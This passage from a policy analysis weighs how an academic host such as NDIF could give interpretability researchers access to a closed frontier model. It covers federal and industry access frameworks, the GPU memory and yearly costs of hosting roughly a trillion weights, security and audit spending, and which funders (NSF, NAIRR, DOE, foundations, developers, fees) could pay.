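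Executive Order 14409 provides a more formal route. The order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities.

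The order's conditions would be a useful starting point for a research contract. They cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection against dishonest insiders, protection of intellectual property, and limits on use and disclosure. But the order doesn't define "access", and 30 days is too short for most interpretability projects. It also expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a rejected researcher couldn't use it to demand a place.

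The framework's details are still obscure, so university lawyers can't easily model a contract on it. An official confirmed in early August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but didn't describe its contents. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't published it on 10 September. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies competing for trusted-partner status while outsiders struggled to understand the programme.

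### Why a developer might sign without a legal duty

The order rules out using its framework to create a mandatory licence for AI models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form but notes that it builds substantial government machinery. Developers have practical reasons to cooperate. RUSI points out that a close relationship with the US government can bring contracts and an advantage over competitors, and De Mooy thinks companies have probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

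Developers' willingness to sign with governments is poor evidence that they would sign with Northeastern, because an academic host has no large contracts to award and can't restrict a company's sales. The Federation of American Scientists argues that even the government's framework may offer developers too little, because they can't examine the classified tests or check that officials apply them equally to every firm. An academic host could be more transparent by publishing its rules and contract.

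Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia made a broader commitment on 29 September 2026, when they signed a two-page accord with President Trump. One of its provisions is that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have an independent external auditor or evaluator check whether their internal controls work. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

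A developer could keep this promise by hiring one auditor, without opening its model to academics. The accord's provision for the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards may be more useful. If only one company admits researchers, it risks having its faults published while its competitors' stay hidden. That disadvantage would shrink if several companies adopted the same research contract at the same time, and universities could negotiate once.

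RUSI says that under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can request information, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. Those experts work for the regulator, so the Act doesn't give other academics a right to pursue their own questions. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it regulates them. A research host with no enforcement powers might persuade developers more easily, provided the contract made clear when the host had to pass findings to a regulator.

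Unless developers are required to take part or paid a large sum, they gain mostly free research, a better reputation and early warning of faults. These benefits might justify the risk for an older model, particularly if the developer hosted it and a limited number of teams signed a standard contract. They are much less likely to justify it for the newest model, whose weights are worth the most and whose flaws could now lead to an export order.

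## What it would cost and who could pay

Developers may not want to pay for opening a closed model to academics if they would gain little from it. NDIF couldn't easily cover the cost from its present budget, because supporting a single closed model would probably cost about as much each year as the whole service receives now.

### The present budget and hardware

NSF announced its $9 million grant (award 2408455) in May 2024. The award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028 and averages $2.25 million a year. NSF commits the money in stages. It started with $1,609,400 and had raised the total to $6,191,643 by 12 August 2025, according to HigherGov's copy of the award record. That left about $2.8 million of the announced sum uncommitted, which NSF may have released or cut since. The record shows no contribution from outside the federal government.

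NDIF costs more than $9 million, because separate NSF awards pay for NCSA's computers. NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI* describes a $4.9 million supplement for nodes on Delta that can run models needing more than a terabyte of GPU memory. This money may have paid for NDIF's largest node, which fits that description.

In mid-2026, NDIF listed one node with eight H200 GPUs and six nodes with four A40s each. *The Fabric* confirms both types of GPU but not how many of each NDIF has. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the H200 node has 1,128 GB. An A40 has 48 GB, which gives each A40 node 192 GB.

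At 2 bytes per weight, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 takes up 140 GB and fits on an A40 node. The 405-billion-parameter version takes up 810 GB, so only the H200 node can hold it. DeepSeek R1 needs 671 GB even at 1 byte per weight, and the H200 node can't hold it and the larger Llama at once. These sizes probably explain why NDIF keeps two of its models "hot" and two "warm". A large closed model would have to take turns with DeepSeek R1 and the larger Llama on a machine that also runs other people's jobs. Its developer would be unlikely to accept that, so NDIF would need another machine.

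### Fitting a trillion weights into memory

Developers generally don't disclose the size of their leading closed models, but a trillion weights is a reasonable example, since Amazon's open-weight Ergo has about 1.1 trillion.

At 2 bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up 2,000 GB, nearly twice the memory of eight H200s. At 1 byte per weight, they take up 1,000 GB and leave 128 GB free, or 16 GB per GPU. If the closed model's activations were as large as those of Llama 3.1 405B, which take up 4.1 GB for a 1,000-token prompt, the free memory would hold the activations for about 31 such prompts.

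In practice it would hold fewer, because the model also needs working memory for every user's text. Computing gradients takes even more memory, since the GPUs have to keep many more intermediate values until the backward pass. The host might have to run one team's experiment at a time and give up the co-tenancy that makes NDIF economical.

Storing each weight in 1 byte rounds its value, so researchers would be studying a slightly different model from the one customers use, unless the developer also serves customers the rounded version.

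Two H200 nodes would hold the model at 2 bytes per weight, with 256 GB to spare. A single node of eight B300s, newer Nvidia GPUs with 270 GB of memory each, would also hold it, with 160 GB to spare.

### What a year of GPU time costs

The table calculates yearly totals by multiplying three hourly prices by the 8,760 hours in a year. The on-demand prices are from early December 2026 and were published by CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. The prices for reserved machines are what AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charged from July to October, as listed in its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. The market prices are for 28 November and come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

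| Hardware | Memory | Space left by a trillion weights | CoreWeave, on demand | AWS, reserved | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen H200s | 2,256 GB | 256 GB at 2 bytes | $1.14 million | $0.84–0.96 million | $0.96 million |
| Eight B200s | 1,440 GB | 440 GB at 1 byte | $1.01 million | $0.87 million | $0.67 million |
| Eight B300s | 2,160 GB | 160 GB at 2 bytes, 1,160 GB at 1 byte | $1.32 million | $0.98 million | $0.76 million |

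A fair estimate for one copy of one model is therefore about $1 million a year. A long contract should cost less than these short-term rates. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts for H100s cost $2.35 per GPU-hour in March 2026, while CoreWeave's on-demand price in December was $8.07.

Prices have also been rising, which is a problem for a host with a fixed grant. The one-year H100 price had risen almost 40% since October 2025, and on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out. AWS raised its reservation prices by about 20% in July, its second increase of the year, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). The market price of an H200 rose 14.7% in the last week of November. A host would be wise to fix the price for a model's whole term before promising researchers that the model will stay available.

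Running the model for fewer hours could also save money. Ten hours every weekday is 2,600 hours a year, which would cost $391,000 for eight B300s at CoreWeave's on-demand price. Astronomers already work with scheduled telescope time, and fixed hours would mean fewer hours for security staff to monitor. CoreWeave's spot price is lower still, at $378,000 for a full year, but a provider can take back a spot machine at short notice, so the host would have to keep moving secret weights from one machine to another.

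Buying hardware may be cheaper than renting it. NSF paid nearly $30 million to deploy and operate DeltaAI, including a supplement. NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network* attributes 132 four-GPU nodes to NSF and NAIRR, so each GPU cost about $57,000. Renting one H200 from AWS costs at least $52,000 a year. DeltaAI's GPUs have less memory than H200s, and the university may bear costs not included in NSF's figure. Even so, a host that expected to run closed models for several years should probably buy, provided a developer would trust machines on a campus with its model.

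Keeping an old version of a model for later replications costs almost nothing if nobody is running it. At CoreWeave's price for rarely used storage, an encrypted 2,000 GB file costs $30 a month. A host that ran the old and new versions side by side would have to pay for a second set of GPUs.

### What secrecy adds to the bill

An organization that hosts open-weight models can share machines among many uses and needs only ordinary security. The next table gives a neutral host's estimated yearly spending on a single closed model. Apart from the computing prices, the figures are rough assumptions, because no academic host has published accounts for such a service.

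| Item | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Eight dedicated B300s | $984,000 | Sourced price: AWS, $112.32 an hour |
| Two separate servers for logins, logs and sandboxes | $136,000 | Sourced price: CoreWeave, $7.78 an hour each |
| Security staff | $500,000–1,250,000 | Estimate: two to five people at $250,000 each, including benefits |
| Outside audits and authorized attacks | $100,000–300,000 | Estimate |
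| Legal work | $50,000–200,000 | Estimate, probably higher in the first year |
| Insurance | $100,000–200,000 | Estimate: 1–2% of $10 million in cover |
| Review of 20 unusual jobs or exports a week | $61,000 | Estimate: 28 minutes each, as in the 2024 trial, at $125 an hour |
| **Total** | **$1.9–3.1 million** | |

Staffing is the most uncertain cost. Someone has to be on duty at all hours if the host wants to freeze a suspicious account immediately, and filling one post around the clock takes about five people. A university that already has a security team on call could share the cost with other projects.

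Isolated machines can cost little more than ordinary ones. AWS charges $117 an hour for eight B300s in its separate region for US government work, 4% more than in its ordinary regions. But that region doesn't stop a researcher's code from reading weights, so the host would still need the staff and the audits.

The review estimate assumes that software approves ordinary experiments. Automatic checks are financially necessary as well as convenient for researchers. If 100 researchers each ran five jobs per working day, they would submit 125,000 jobs a year. If each job took one reviewer 28 minutes, review would cost about $7.3 million a year, several times as much as the GPUs.

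The total leaves out the engineering needed to make nnsight safe for secret weights, which would be a large one-off cost. It also leaves out university overhead, which often adds about 50% to a federal grant's eligible costs.

A developer that hosted its own model would spend much less. It already has the security staff, wouldn't need to insure another organisation's copy, and pays closer to cost for its GPUs. Its main new expenses would be the dedicated machines and the software that confines researchers' code. This would save public money, but the host would no longer be neutral.

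### Requests for federal money

Bau and colleagues made three requests in their 2025 submission. The first was sustained funding for interpretability research, including NDIF, and they named programmes at NSF, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, as possible sources. The second was the NIST working group on standards. The third was for the government to direct NSF, DOE and the Defense Department to build computing resources reserved for interpretability. They didn't estimate what any of this would cost. Bau runs NDIF and McGrath's company would be eligible for some of the grants, so both had a stake in the outcome.

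A later memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, cites the submission and recommends that the government make interpretability a "strategic priority" in its national plan for AI research. The White House budget office could then tell agencies to request money for it, and Congress would decide how much to provide. The memo suggests grants, prizes, tax credits for companies that invest in interpretability, and promises to buy products that don't exist yet.

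The memo's other two recommendations would do more to open up proprietary models. One is for research agreements among AI companies, interpretability organisations and federal laboratories, and the other is for agencies to prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work. A purchasing preference would give developers a commercial motive, which an academic host can't offer. But according to the memo, ranking models by interpretability is currently difficult, and agencies can't reward interpretability without a good way to measure it.

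The White House adopted part of this agenda in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan recommended that DARPA lead an interpretability programme involving CAISI and NSF, and that the next national research plan prioritise the subject. It also supported giving academics more access to private companies' computing and models through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an NSF-led programme that shares computing, data and models with researchers. The plan itself provided no money and did not recommend the NIST working group.

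The budgets that followed have been much less encouraging. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut NSF by 57%, to $3.9 billion. Congress instead provided $8.75 billion, 3.4% less than the year before, including $30 million for NAIRR, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026). The request favoured AI over other subjects, but NSF's breakdown showed AI spending in its computing directorate, which funds NDIF, falling from $342 million in 2024 to $285 million.

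The same disagreement continues over fiscal 2027. The administration requested about $3.96 billion for NSF, the House committee proposed $7 billion and the Senate bill would provide about $8.83 billion, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group. The administration's request, the White House's *National Science Foundation* (2026), includes $3.41 billion for the agency's main research account, less than half of what Congress provided for 2026. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December 2026. The advocacy group also says members of Congress are increasingly worried about agencies delaying or failing to spend money already approved. NDIF could therefore lose a payment even in a year when Congress protected NSF's total budget.

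NSF could afford to fund a closed-model host. AAU's *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026) puts NSF's spending on AI researchers and infrastructure at $700 million a year, so $3 million would be less than half of one per cent. But NSF might not choose to spend it this way. NSF presented a $100 million investment in AI research institutes as support for the Action Plan, and much of the institutes' work uses AI to study other things, such as materials. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes a far larger commitment to AI as a scientific tool, made while overall federal research funding was due to fall. Researchers who want to study AI itself have to compete with these uses for funding.

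Money was apparently not the obstacle to the NIST request. Federal Budget IQ reports that the 2026 agreement gave NIST at least $55 million for AI, many times what a working group would cost.

### Possible payers and their influence

No single payer could cover the full cost and also be free of conflicts of interest. The second column of the table is a judgement about what each payer could reasonably fund.

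| Payer | What it could fund | How it might affect independence |
|---|---|---|
| NSF and NAIRR | Research projects, training, software and some computing | Little developer influence, but political priorities and yearly budgets matter |
| Department of Energy | Large, secure machines and the staff to run them | Could favour national security topics and exclude foreign researchers |
| Philanthropy | Audits, legal work and an admissions board | Depends on the donor, especially one with shares in an AI company |
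| Developers | GPUs and engineers | Could withdraw support after an unwelcome finding |
| User fees | Part of the running costs | Favours rich laboratories and companies |

NAIRR has the most suitable structure. NDIF already names it as a supporter, and NSF reports that its pilot has supported more than 800 projects with help from over 25 private-sector partners. In September 2026, NSF set up an operations centre for NAIRR, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre could handle applications to use a closed model, but it couldn't buy the GPUs. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the centre's award is capped at $35 million over five years and excludes research and infrastructure purchases.

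Congress is considering a more permanent arrangement. According to Congress Docket, a Senate bill would establish NAIRR in law and include models from nongovernmental contributors among its shared resources, so a developer could perhaps contribute access to a closed model. *The Great American AI Act*, a House discussion draft, has a section on NAIRR and another that would require a report on the security of model weights.

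DOE has the most computing. Duke University's *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request* reports a request for $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at two DOE laboratories, Argonne and Oak Ridge. A fraction of one of those machines would be enough, and OpenAI has already put a model on a DOE laboratory's computer. Argonne and Oak Ridge do a lot of open science, so they would suit academics better than Los Alamos. But DOE has its own research priorities, so a grammar project might wait a long time behind one on fusion.

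A foundation could cover the full cost for a few years and accept more risk than a government agency. But its grant would eventually end, and a developer is unlikely to spend months negotiating over a host that may close in two years. Philanthropic money would probably be most useful for paying the people who choose researchers, keep the logs and hear appeals, because developers' money would do the most harm there.

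Developers could easily afford the GPUs. A million dollars is about 1% of what Bau estimates they spend on electricity to train a large model. They also have experience supporting academic computing. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among NAIRR's partners. But a company that donates computing month by month can end a project by not renewing its donation. A developer could reduce that risk by paying for a model's full term in advance, into an account the host controls. Several developers could also pay into a common fund, so that no one company's withdrawal would close the service.

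Fees would make the host less dependent on any of these organisations, but they would have to be high. If 100 teams shared the estimated cost equally, each would pay $19,000 to $31,000 a year. A company or well-funded laboratory might be able to afford that, but most graduate students and smaller colleges could not. The host could charge companies more and academics little or nothing, although it would then need to make sure paying customers didn't get the best hours on the machine.

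The most workable combination is probably for developers to fund the machines, a foundation to fund the oversight and NSF to fund the research. It would be slow to arrange, because each funder would want to know that the other two had committed.

### Whether open-weight models are a better use of the money

NDIF could improve its selection of open-weight models before spending anything on a closed one. CoreWeave's *Specifications and availability for the H100 (InfiniBand) GPU instance* recommends compressed versions of Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 for a node of eight H100s, which has 640 GB of memory. NDIF's H200 node has 1,128 GB, so it could run any of these models now, though NDIF would have to unload Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek R1 first. The cost would mostly be staff time to get each model working with nnsight.

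The comparison is less close with new money. The $1.9–3.1 million for one closed model would pay for two or three nodes of eight B300s, at roughly $1 million a year each, to host large open-weight models. Each node can run Ergo at 1 byte per weight, with about 1,060 GB left for experiments.

It's hard to tell how many more people this would help. NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used the service or its library, nnsight, but doesn't say how many needed NDIF's computers. Many people can run nnsight on a small model themselves. A better guide would be the number of people who couldn't study a large open-weight model because they had no host for it. NDIF could provide an estimate by publishing how often users request models it can't load.

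Public money should go to open-weight models first, because they would serve most researchers at a lower cost and with fewer restrictions. NDIF's current selection is also old enough that an upgrade would make a large difference. The extra money for a closed model would pay for answers about that particular model. The developer, its large customers and regulators have more reason to want those answers than a linguist or a neuroscientist does, so they should pay most of the bill.

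That order of priority would still allow a small trial. If a developer hosted an older model on its own machines and paid for the GPUs, researchers who study open-weight models wouldn't lose any nodes. NSF or a foundation might need to provide only a few hundred thousand dollars a year for an admissions board, an outside audit and the first research teams.
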